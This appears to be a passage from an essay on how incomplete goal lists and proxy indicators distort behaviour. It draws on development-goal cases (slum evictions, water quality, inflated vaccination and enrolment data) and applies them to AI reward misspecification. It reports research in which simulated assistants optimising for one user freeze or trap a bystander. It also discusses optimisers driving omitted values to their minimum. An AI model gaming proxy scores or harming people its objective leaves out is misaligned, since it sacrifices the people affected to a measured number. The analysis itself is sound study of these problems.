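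The planning scholar Marie Huchzermeyer shows in *'Slum' Upgrading and 'Slum' Eradication under MDG Seven Target Eleven* how much the slogan "Cities Without Slums" differed from the target. The target covered little more than a tenth of the estimated 924 million people living in slums in 2001, and a country could improve residents' lives without removing the settlements. A country could also demolish slums, which would satisfy the slogan but make the residents worse off. UN-Habitat's detailed reports explained that the slogan was a long-term vision, but its leaders and press releases repeatedly called it the target.

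Several African governments then used the slogan. In 2005, South Africa's housing minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, cited the Millennium Goals when she promised to eradicate slums by 2014. The province of KwaZulu-Natal passed a law in 2007 that widened the state's powers to evict people, and a provincial minister defended it in court as a way to address the goals. In Kenya, a slum-upgrading programme gradually became a plan to remove all shanties within ten years. After evictions in Port Harcourt in Nigeria, local campaigners complained that Nigerian states had taken the UN's slogan as a call to get rid of poor communities.

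It is hard to know how many evictions the slogan caused, because officials in all three countries also wanted modern cities that would attract investors, and South Africa was preparing for the 2010 football World Cup. The largest clearances Huchzermeyer mentions were in Abuja, but the authorities there were enforcing the city's master plan. By 2007, those clearances had cost over 800,000 residents their homes, according to estimates by housing-rights groups. The slogan may mainly have given governments a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do.

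UN-Habitat was not held accountable for the misreading. In 2005, a UN task force expressed unease about the target and proposed adding a phrase about providing alternatives to new slums. But according to Huchzermeyer, UN-Habitat gave countries such as South Africa no corrective guidance during the goals' first decade, and it praised South Africa for keeping slum growth down. Abahlali baseMjondolo, a shack dwellers' movement, brought about the correction in South Africa by challenging the KwaZulu-Natal law. In 2009, the Constitutional Court struck down the law's central section on evictions.

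The monitoring could not have revealed the damage, because it did not count people whose lives had got worse. In 2010, UN-Habitat announced that 227 million people had escaped slums, more than twice the target. A language model that grades answers against written criteria could be misled in a similar way if a criterion's heading covered more than its text.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists have a standard model of how rewarding one thing can damage another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduce it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

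In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. If the measurement is accurate, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - kB_2.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $k$ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The bonus should therefore be smaller if the unmeasured task is valuable or if the two tasks compete strongly for time. It can be right to pay no bonus for useful work, even if the employer can measure that work perfectly. But if doing one task makes the other easier, $k$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$.

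Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus if the tasks compete fully for the worker's attention and the result is worthless without the unmeasured task. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches and is willing to divide the time as the school asks. AI training has no close equivalent to a fixed wage. A model that gets no reward for anything stays as it was, which is fine if it already does the unmeasured part of the job well but gives it no way to improve.

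Another of their remedies is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that no worker has a reason to neglect the second kind. This helps only if someone still funds the second job. Development agencies did something similar when they ran separate programmes for vaccines or skilled birth attendance, but according to the case study on maternal health, these programmes received funding at the expense of national health systems.

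AI researchers have borrowed this way of thinking. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI rewards to people drafting a contract, since neither can completely translate what they want into terms that can guide behaviour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an employee has interests of her own that may conflict with her employer's, whereas an AI system has no values beyond the objective its developers give it, so the conflict comes from gaps and errors in that objective. This is probably too simple for language models, which carry habits from one stage of training into the next, but it explains why the contents of the list matter so much.

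### When an incomplete list does harm

Suppose a health ministry has ten units of effort to divide between vaccination, $x$, and the general quality of its clinics, $y$. The value of its work is

$$V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}.$$

The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit spent on either item does more good than the tenth. The ministry initially spends 1 unit on vaccination and 9 on clinics, which gives a value of 1 + 3 = 4. Donors then start rewarding it only for vaccination.

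Moving effort across until the split is (5, 5) raises the value to 4.47, its maximum. Each further unit takes more value from the clinics than it adds to vaccination, so the value falls back to 4 at (9, 1) and to 3.16 at (10, 0). The partial list therefore helps until the split is even and does harm after that. The rewarded figure rises throughout, so anyone who watched only that figure would see steady progress.

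Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only *J* of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the system increases its objective as far as it can. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources left there could still have been used to increase the objective.

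That isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level of something may be tolerable. The main theorem says when the loss is sure to be severe. Write $U(s)$ for the person's utility in a state of the world $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the condition that resources allow that state. Whatever utility level $u$ one names, optimising an incomplete objective will eventually bring the person down to $u$ or lower if two conditions hold:

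- For every utility level, the set of states that are possible and at least that good is compact, which here means that it has limits in every direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. How low it has to be able to go depends on $u$.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. If it fails, the system can push some incomplete objective to its limit without a guaranteed loss. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, the extra utility per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and every increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

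The second condition explains why the ministry's loss stops at 3.16. Effort on clinics can't fall below zero, and in this example zero effort is bad but not catastrophic. The loss would be much greater if the list omitted something that could deteriorate a long way, such as peace or a stable climate. The rooms in Skalse and colleagues' cleaning example, by contrast, could only be clean or dirty.

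Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two because these are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two attributes are rewarded. The theorem fits such a system better than it fits a ministry, because officials would face protests from patients and doctors long before they reached (10, 0), whereas an optimiser continues unless somebody stops it.

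### Did the goals speed up progress?

Defenders of the goals can accept the theory and reply that the goals were supposed to shift effort toward important things that governments had neglected. A country at (1, 9), for example, should do more vaccination. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this reply a mathematical basis. If an objective lists the attributes for which extra resources would currently do the most good, and the system doesn't waste resources, small gains in the score are also real gains. This holds only near the starting point, so someone has to revise the list before the system moves too far from it.

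The reply fits some countries and items much better than others. Many countries had already reached or nearly reached universal primary enrolment when the UN set the goals. They were closer to (9, 1), and, as Fukuda-Parr argues in ECDPM's *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses*, a target for more enrolment made little sense for them. The requirement for robust data also kept some of the most neglected subjects off the list.

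*Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) tests whether the listed items improved faster by extending the trends of the 1990s to 2015 and comparing them with what happened. It estimates that 21.0 to 29.7 million more people survived than the old trends would have predicted, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The total consists of 8.8 to 17.3 million children, 8.7 million people kept alive by HIV treatment, 3.1 million fewer tuberculosis deaths and around half a million mothers. The range is wide because the number of children roughly doubles depending on whether the earlier trend runs from 1990 to 2000 or from 1996 to 2001.

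Primary schooling improved faster too, with an estimated 111 million more people completing it than if the old trend had continued. Progress on other listed items did not speed up. Access to sanitation stayed close to its earlier trend, and 99 million fewer people had an improved water source than if the 1990s trend had continued. Hunger fell more slowly than before, leaving 169 million more people undernourished than the trend implied. Forest cover, one of the environmental indicators, shrank by more than 700,000 square kilometres in developing countries.

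These figures show that something changed after 2000, but McArthur and Rasmussen did not test whether the goals caused the change. (McArthur had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the Secretary-General on achieving the goals.) Brookings' *Seven Million Lives Saved* also distinguishes progress towards the goals from progress because of them. Child deaths could have fallen because governments and aid agencies spent more on health, water and immunisation, or because of economic growth, as the IEA's *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?* points out. Díaz-Martínez and Gibbons credit much of the 47 per cent fall in child mortality since 1990 to veterans of an earlier child-survival campaign, who worked together to overcome the goal's limitations.

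McArthur and Rasmussen point to the institutions behind each item to explain why progress was fast on HIV and child deaths but slow on water and hunger, a difference that growth alone does not explain well. Global health gained large new public bodies, private donors and a great deal of research during these years, while it is less clear who was responsible for hunger or sanitation. The aid figures fit this explanation, since the listed item that gained most had an organised movement behind it. If the explanation is right, being on the list had a weak effect by itself, and the goals probably deserve less credit for the progress, and less blame for the neglect, than either side tends to give them.

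## From valued item to indicator: safe water, schooling and freedom

Each item on a list needs a statistic to track it, and the choice of statistic can affect whether a target appears to have been met. According to the official statistic, the world halved the share of people without safe drinking water five years ahead of the deadline, but it fell well short by a statistic that accounted for water quality. The UN has since adopted a stricter indicator, so the case also shows the benefits and drawbacks of fixing a flawed one.

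### "Improved" water

The Millennium target was to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the proportion of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water. The joint monitoring programme of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, tracked progress by counting people who used an *improved source*, meaning one built in a way that should protect the water from contamination. Piped supplies, public taps, boreholes, rainwater, and protected wells and springs counted as improved, while rivers, ponds and open wells did not. The indicator did not measure whether the water was clean.

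Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012), in *Global Access to Safe Water*, explain that when the UN set the goals, it had no credible alternative to tracking the type of water source people used, because hardly any national data on water quality existed. By the official count, the share of people using unimproved sources fell from 23 per cent in 1990 to 11 per cent, or 783 million people, in 2010. The Secretary-General announced in 2012 that the world had met the target.

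The indicator also made it hard to compare water with sanitation, which was part of the same target. According to *Does Global Progress on Sanitation Really Lag behind Water?*, sanitation faced a harder test because it had to reach the household, while a shared community supply was enough for water to count as improved. Sanitation was in a bad state, and it seemed so far behind water that people began to speak of a "sanitation crisis". Yet *Hygiene, Sanitation, and Water* noted that fewer people had a water supply at home than basic sanitation at home.

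### Testing the water

Onda and colleagues wanted to know how many people were drinking contaminated water from improved sources. In 2004 and 2005, survey teams had tested about 1,600 improved sources in each of five countries (Ethiopia, Jordan, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Tajikistan) for bacteria that indicate faecal contamination. Almost every piped supply in Jordan passed, compared with 77 per cent in Nigeria. Other improved sources, such as boreholes and protected wells, often did worse. In Ethiopia only 55 per cent passed, and in Nicaragua about a third.

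To extend these results to the rest of the world, Onda and colleagues condensed seven national characteristics, including income, quality of government, rainfall and childhood diarrhoea, into a few composite variables. They fitted statistical models that used these variables to predict what share of a country's piped supplies, and what share of its other improved sources, would be clean. They then applied the predictions to the official number of people using each kind of source.

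The result was that 1 billion of the 5.8 billion people with an improved source were using contaminated water. Adding the 783 million with unimproved sources, which the researchers assumed were all unsafe, gives 1.8 billion people, or 28 per cent of the world's population. The same correction raised the 1990 baseline from 23 to 37 per cent. The target was half the baseline, or about 18 per cent, so the world was still 10 percentage points short in 2010, and the researchers projected that it would miss by 8 points in 2015.

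The estimate of 1.8 billion is rough. The model for piped water uses data from five countries, and the model for other sources uses data from four. The stated range for contaminated improved sources, 0.75 to 1.6 billion people, is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty in the field results. A single test can miss contamination that comes and goes, and clean water can become dirty on the way home. But some people treat their water, and some unimproved sources are probably clean.

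The finding that the world was behind on the target depends more on an assumption about the past. Nobody had comparable tests from 1990, so Onda and colleagues applied the contamination rates from 2004–2005 to that year. If improved sources were much dirtier in 1990, progress was faster than they estimated. But if 28 per cent of people had unsafe water in 2010, the 1990 figure would have to be at least 56 per cent for the world to have met the target by 2010. About 43 per cent of people with improved sources would then have had contaminated water in 1990, compared with about 19 per cent in 2010. Such a large improvement is possible but would be surprising.

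None of this is evidence of gaming, but the improved-source indicator was a poor measure and left an opening for it. A ministry got the same credit for a new borehole whether or not it ever tested the water, so it could save money on testing without affecting its figure.

### A stricter indicator

The Sustainable Development Goals count only *safely managed* water. As WHO and UNICEF's *Indicator 6.1.1* (2021) sets out, the water must still come from an improved source, but it must also pass three tests:

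- It is available on the premises, which includes the yard.
- It is available when needed, meaning that the household reports having enough, or that water flows for at least 12 hours a day or four days a week.
- It is free of faecal contamination and of the main chemical contaminants, arsenic and fluoride.

The latest official figures, in UNICEF's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025), put coverage of safely managed water at 74 per cent in 2024, up from 68 per cent in 2015. That left 2.1 billion people without it. Only about 400 million of them used unimproved sources or surface water. Almost all of the other 1.7 billion would have counted as successes under the Millennium indicator.

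Many countries lack the data that the new indicator needs. In 2021, the monitoring programme could produce national estimates covering only 45 per cent of the world's population. But demand for the data has helped to create some of it. WHO and UNICEF credit the new indicator with much of the growing interest in testing water during household surveys. This supports Langford and Winkler's objection to leaving out subjects that lack data.

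The programme combines the three tests leniently. It calculates the share of people who pass each test, separately for urban and rural areas, and takes the lowest of the three shares. If 70 per cent of people have water on the premises, 70 per cent have it when they need it and 70 per cent have clean water, the official figure is 70 per cent. But the share who pass all three tests could be between 10 and 70 per cent, depending on how much the groups overlap. A government could also improve the figure by raising the lowest share, even if the households that benefited still failed another test.

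Researchers who require each household to pass every test get much lower coverage. Wolf, Johnston and colleagues estimated in *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene* (2023) that 37.9 per cent of people in low- and middle-income countries had safely managed water in 2019. They explain that the official method takes the lowest of the shares passing each test because few countries have data on all three tests for the same households. They also adjusted for contamination after collection, which the official figure leaves out.

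A study in *Science* by Esther Greenwood and colleagues combined surveys of more than 60,000 households in 27 countries with satellite and other geographical data to model water services across 135 low- and middle-income countries. The study estimated that only one person in three in those countries had safely managed water in 2020, leaving more than 4.4 billion people without it, twice the official figure (Vonarburg, 2024, *Four billion people estimated to lack safe drinking water services*). Greenwood told Semafor that part of the difference comes from looking at households rather than whole populations (*global access to safe drinking water may be significantly overestimated*). About half of the 135 countries had no earlier national estimate, so the figure for them depends heavily on the model.

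### Does the new indicator track health?

A better indicator of safe water should also be more closely linked to health. In *Safely managed drinking water service use and child diarrhoea*, Greenwood, Freymond and colleagues (2026) tested this with surveys of 26,796 households with young children in 24 countries. After adjusting for wealth, sanitation, the mother's education and other differences, they found that children in households with an improved source were just as likely to have had diarrhoea in the previous two weeks as other children. Children in households that met the full new standard had a 10 per cent lower risk. The data rely on carers' memories, and unmeasured differences between households may explain some of the result, but the findings suggest that the revision brought the indicator closer to the goal.

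The official test for contamination applies where people collect their water, but in about a third of the households that met the official standard, the water stored at home was contaminated. Clean water at the point of collection made no clear difference to diarrhoea by itself, but water that was still clean when people used it, after storage, was associated with a 9 per cent lower risk.

Greenwood and colleagues explain that the indicator covers water only up to the point of collection because people generally hold the provider responsible until then and the household responsible afterwards. It seems unfair to judge a water company by what happens in people's kitchens, but that is where children drink the water that can make them ill. Someone writing a rubric for medical answers has the same problem. A criterion can check that the model's advice is correct, but the patient benefits only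 if she understands it and can follow it.

### Enrolment and learning

A place in school makes learning possible without guaranteeing it, in roughly the same way that an improved source makes safe water possible. The net enrolment ratio counts a child whether or not she attends regularly, has a teacher who turns up, or understands the language of the lessons. Completing primary school is closer to the goal, but a child can finish and still learn very little. Of the three Millennium indicators for schooling, only the literacy rate among young people measured a result of teaching, and it changes slowly because it covers people who left school years earlier.

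As with water, the UN later added a more direct measure of schooling to the official indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals, the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics. This closes much of the gap between indicator and goal, but it may be easier to game than the water tests. Apart from testing on a good day or tampering with the sample, the main way to pass a water test for bacteria is to remove the bacteria. But a school can raise its scores by drilling pupils on the kinds of question the test uses, as the critics in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example feared, and the pupils may still struggle with an ordinary book. A direct measure is therefore hardest to game when the easiest way to pass it is to deliver the good itself.

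### Can freedom be measured?

Even a perfect reading test would measure a functioning rather than a capability. Similarly, the water target was for access, which is an opportunity, but its indicator measured use. The difference hardly matters for water, since few people with a clean tap would choose to drink from a river, but it matters a great deal for voting, work or family life.

AI researchers have a quantity that looks like a direct measure of freedom. *Empowerment* is the influence that a person's actions have over what happens later. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trace the definition to work by Klyubin and colleagues. Write $s$ for the person's present situation, $A$ for what she does over the next few steps and $S'$ for the situation she ends up in. Her empowerment is

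$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first $H$ is an observer's uncertainty about where she will end up, and the second is the uncertainty left after the observer learns what she did. The difference, $I$, is the mutual information. It is large when she could end up in many different situations and her own actions determine which. The maximum is over all the ways she could assign probabilities to her possible actions.

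A woman at a crossroads can take any of four open roads, each leading to a different place. If she is equally likely to take any of them, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will go, and none once her choice is known, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose a landslide blocks two of the roads, and if she tries either she stays at the crossroads. She can end up in only three places, so her empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If instead a bus takes her to one of the four places at random, her empowerment is zero because nothing she does affects where she ends up.

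The maximum is difficult to compute, so recent work on assistants mostly uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. This brings back a difficulty that the capability approach was meant to avoid. If the woman takes the north road every day, her actions never vary, so her effective empowerment is zero even when all four roads are open. It is zero whether she loves the north road or grew up believing that the others were not for her. Sen's fasting person and starving person could get the same score. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating random behaviour, but then they no longer measure anything about her choices.

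Both versions also ignore whether the options are any good. Under either, four roads to rubbish heaps count as much as four roads to a school, a clinic, a market and a friend's house. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses effective empowerment to gauge how capable AI agents are, links it to success on tasks by assuming that rewards are spread uniformly over outcomes, but people's aims are not spread that way. Someone must also decide which differences between situations count. If a designer describes the world only by where people are standing, a change in their health doesn't register. The description then largely determines what counts, as a list would, but nobody has had to defend what it includes.

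### Assistants that maximise empowerment

Empowerment is attractive for AI because an assistant doesn't need to guess what a person wants. Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to writing software, where assistants often produce a long block of code with a wrong assumption in it that the programmer then has to find and fix. They trained an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

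Their method starts from programs that people have already written. It cuts each program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the next stretch of text is. The new assistant learns to produce the longest stretch for which

$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\text{next stretch} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold the researchers choose. The reasoning is that when a programmer types something predictable, her actions have little influence on how the program turns out. If the assistant types it for her, she gets to the important choices sooner.

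In one study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, although it made 38 per cent fewer of them, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The result is encouraging, but we can learn little about gaming from it because Ellis and colleagues never rewarded the assistant for raising anyone's empowerment. It learned to imitate selected pieces of human writing, with predictability as a proxy for a lack of influence, so it had no score to exploit. The study also relied mainly on people's preferences to judge whether the assistant had helped them.

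In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used effective empowerment as a reward and asked what happened to other people nearby. Their simulated world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and the assistant learns to help the user. The researchers count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

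They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and another to infer the user's goal from their behaviour and help them reach it. The second assistant's target is close to a preference-based one, since it depends on what the user's choices reveal about their goal. Each percentage below is the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

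| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of target made no statistically significant difference with the two weaker assistants but a large one with the two stronger assistants, where the assistant that served the user's inferred goal did far more harm. It repeatedly froze the bystander for trying to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If that explanation is right, much of the empowerment assistant's advantage comes from how it models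 the bystander, and a different model might remove that advantage.

The empowerment assistant caused harm of its own. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The assistant trained on the user's goal did not do this. In another layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment partly because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. With no assistant at all, the bystander would have stayed stuck. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so the percentages don't show how much freedom the bystanders lost.

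The user really could gain from what each assistant did, so neither was gaming its score in the strict sense. The harm fell on someone the target left out. This resembles the harm to omitted goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that the target here omitted a person. It also illustrates, on a small scale, Nussbaum's point that some freedoms limit others.

Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward for reaching goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first, and that with many bystanders the assistant would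 need to know what each of them could do.

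## Reporting the number: inflated vaccination, enrolment and test data

Onda and colleagues could correct the official water figures because survey teams had visited and tested the sources. For vaccination and schooling, governments rely mainly on *administrative data*, figures compiled from the reports of clinics, schools and ministries. Many of the people who send in those reports benefit from a high figure. Household surveys and repeat tests show that official figures are often far too high, although gaming explains only part of the excess.

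### Who gains from a higher figure

Health workers record each vaccine dose they give. District and regional offices add up the clinics' records, the ministry adds up the districts' totals, and the national result goes to WHO, UNICEF and donors. According to the Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), people at every level may have a reason to exaggerate. Clinic staff have targets to meet, and officials higher up want to reach the benchmarks that the next round of foreign funding depends on. Donors benefit too, since a rising figure suggests their programmes work.

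The chain for schools is similar. Where a ministry allocates teachers and grants by headcount, a head teacher who reports more pupils gets more of both, and so does the local authority. A head teacher with eighty children in a classroom may exaggerate enrolment just to get a second teacher, even if nobody pockets any money.

This makes checks within the reporting chain weak, because the office best placed to question a suspicious report is usually the next one up, which also looks better if the report is accepted.

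### Twenty dollars a child

In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child who received DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi used the governments' own administrative data to count the children.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official coverage with estimates from household surveys in 193 countries. By 2006, the 51 countries that had received payments from Gavi had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million (range 5.7 to 9.2 million). At $20 per additional child, the survey estimate would have entitled those countries to about $150 million, but Gavi had paid them $290 million.

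The University of Washington, where the researchers worked, published a breakdown by country:

| Official count of additional children, compared with surveys | Countries |
|---|---|
| Too high by a factor of four | 6 |
| More than double | 10 |
| Too high, but less than double | 23 |
| Too low | 8 |

These groups add up to 47 countries, and the university did not classify the other four. In Niger and Mali, officially reported coverage was almost 100 per cent, while surveys suggested it was closer to 50.

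The totals don't prove that the payments caused the exaggeration, since Lim and colleagues also found large gaps during an international vaccination campaign that predated Gavi. But they found that the gap between official and survey coverage was larger when a country was receiving payments, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries at once. Stephen Lim said the researchers did not know exactly why. He suggested the cause might be poor record-keeping in health centres or pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets.

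Gavi replied that there was no perfect way to measure coverage and that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because mothers must remember if, when and how often their children were vaccinated. Its board had chosen administrative data because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen governments' systems instead of building parallel ones. Gavi also stressed that the study had found no misuse of funds. Even so, it suspended further payments while a group of experts examined the problem, and it invited Lim's co-author Christopher Murray to join the group. WHO and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates, which combine official reports with surveys and information about vaccine supply. They had concerns about the new method but accepted that it could help some countries find inconsistencies.

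The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) added two objections. The paper it criticized described a complex statistical method without a single equation, which made the method hard to judge. And the eight countries that under-reported lost money by doing so, which does not fit an explanation based on officials' greed.

Mothers' faulty memories could explain why surveys give lower figures, but not why the gap was wider when Gavi was paying. The eight countries that under-reported show there was a lot of ordinary error, though the payments could still have pushed reports upwards on average. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the payments inflated the total, but it can't show which governments, if any, exaggerated on purpose.

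### Did other vaccines show the same gap?

If officials exaggerated DTP3 coverage for the money, the exaggeration should be larger for DTP3 than for vaccines that earned no money. Two comparisons of DTP3 with other vaccines produced different results.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015) argue in *The political economy of bad data* that statistics in Africa are exaggerated because governments mislead foreign donors and because schools and other frontline services mislead governments. Their evidence that governments mislead donors comes from Gavi's payments for DTP3 vaccination. The Center for Global Development, drawing on their work, reports that exaggeration of DTP3 coverage grew after the payments began, while exaggeration of measles coverage, which Gavi did not pay for, stayed about the same.

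Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, found similar inflation for DTP3 and other vaccines. They matched 71 national surveys with administrative data for children born in the same years. The median gap between the two sources was 27 percentage points for DTP3, 26 for the tuberculosis vaccine and 30 for measles. The gaps were larger in countries eligible for Gavi's support, but this was true of every vaccine.

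The two findings can both be true, because Dolan and MacNeil studied children born between 2009 and 2013, after Gavi had suspended the payments. They also counted a dose in the surveys only if the child's vaccination card recorded it. Families lose cards, so the true gaps were probably smaller than 26 to 30 points. Similar gaps would not rule out gaming, because a health worker who invents a visit could invent every dose due at that visit.

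Still, the payments seem unlikely to have been the main reason for inflated figures if unrewarded vaccines later had gaps just as large. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* estimates that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by 5 per cent. That is small compared with the gaps Dolan and MacNeil found, even allowing for lost cards. So the payments probably did lead to some gaming, which made already inflated figures somewhat worse.

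Much of the remaining excess may come from the way officials calculate coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{children recorded as vaccinated}}{\text{children who should be vaccinated}}.$$

The numerator of a coverage rate is too high if clinics count doses they have received but not given, or count a child twice. The denominator is too low if the census is out of date, which inflates coverage for every vaccine at once. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held its last census in 1984. It reported 99 per cent DTP3 coverage for 2025 (Mulumba, Mboussou and colleagues, 2026, *Conference Report on the 2025 Annual Review of the Essential Programme*), while WHO and UNICEF estimated 65 per cent for 2024. When officials counted the infants in Kinshasa, the median health zone had 38 per cent more than the previous year's target population. If the whole country had undercounted by that much, actual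 coverage would have been about 72 per cent instead of the reported 99, even if every clinic's records were accurate.

An honest error of this kind can do as much damage as a lie. The Congolese vaccination programme plans its work from the administrative figures, so it misses chances to find children who need doses. In the first ten months of 2025, 163 of the country's 519 health zones had a confirmed measles outbreak.

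Some of the progress under Gavi was real. Using only household surveys, *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimates that Gavi's support raised DTP vaccination by about 8 percentage points and measles vaccination by about 11. Both estimates are imprecise, and they cover all of Gavi's support, not just the payments per child. But whatever false reporting the scheme encouraged, clinics do not seem to have neglected measles vaccination to give more of the rewarded vaccine.

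### When the school misleads the ministry

Governments can inflate figures, but they can also be deceived by inflated figures from others. In 2003, Kenya replaced fees in government primary schools with grants from the central government. Families had paid the fees for children who were at the school, but the size of the grant depended on how many pupils the head teacher reported.

According to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), the enrolment rate reported by Kenya's education ministry jumped in 2003 and kept rising, while two independent surveys showed no increase. The parents who answered the surveys had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Kimenyi, Mwabu and Sandefur (2011), in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School*, also concluded that free schooling had not been enough to raise enrolment in public schools.

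Kenya was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Across 21 African countries, enrolment rose by 3.1 percentage points more in administrative data than in surveys, which made the average improvement look about a third larger than it was. Before countries abolished fees, official enrolment exceeded the survey figure by 2.4 points. The gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards, according to the Center for Global Development. In 15 countries outside Africa, official figures were slightly lower than the surveys.

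Part of the African gap may arise without false reporting, because registers record who has enrolled, whereas surveys often measure who has attended recently. When enrolment becomes free, more families may register a child who then rarely attends, which would widen the gap. Private schools, however, often fail to report their pupils, which lowers the official figure and can hide some of the exaggeration by public schools.

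A ministry that relies on inflated data sends money and teachers to the schools that exaggerate most, and it may believe that a reform has worked when it hasn't. In Tanzania, official data suggested that the country was close to universal primary enrolment, but surveys found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not enrolled.

### Can paying people make reports more honest?

Paying for results can make reported figures more accurate. The International Growth Centre's *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (2026) describes such a case among public health workers who visit households and report their own visits each week. Without payment per visit, about 36 per cent of the reported visits had never happened. The false share rose from about one in ten on Mondays to about two thirds by Saturday, as the weekly deadline approached.

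When workers received a fixed payment for every visit they reported, the share of false reports late in the week fell from 56 to 42 per cent. Another scheme, which paid more for visits early in the week, increased visits by about 8 per cent without increasing fabrication.

A likely explanation is that the workers were inventing visits to make up for ones they had not made, and had fewer to invent once the pay gave them a reason to start earlier. Gavi's money, by contrast, went to governments, and the nurses who recorded the doses might see none of it. One study of one type of worker is limited evidence, but it suggests that a reward's effect depends on whether it makes the real work or the false entry more attractive.

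### The same pupils and the same questions

A government can also get inflated figures when it attaches no formal reward to them. Since 2011, the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has given annual tests to all six to seven million pupils in the first eight grades of its government schools. Teachers supervise the tests and mark them in their own schools. The results don't affect teachers' pay or promotion, or whether pupils move up a grade. The state wanted them to show which pupils and schools needed extra help.

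Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, audited the results in 283 schools. A month after the official test in January 2017, outside staff supervised a second test that repeated some of the multiple-choice questions, and the research team marked it. For the same pupils and the same questions, the share of correct answers was:

| Subject | Official test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
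| Mathematics | 64% | 25% |
| Hindi | 72% | 38% |

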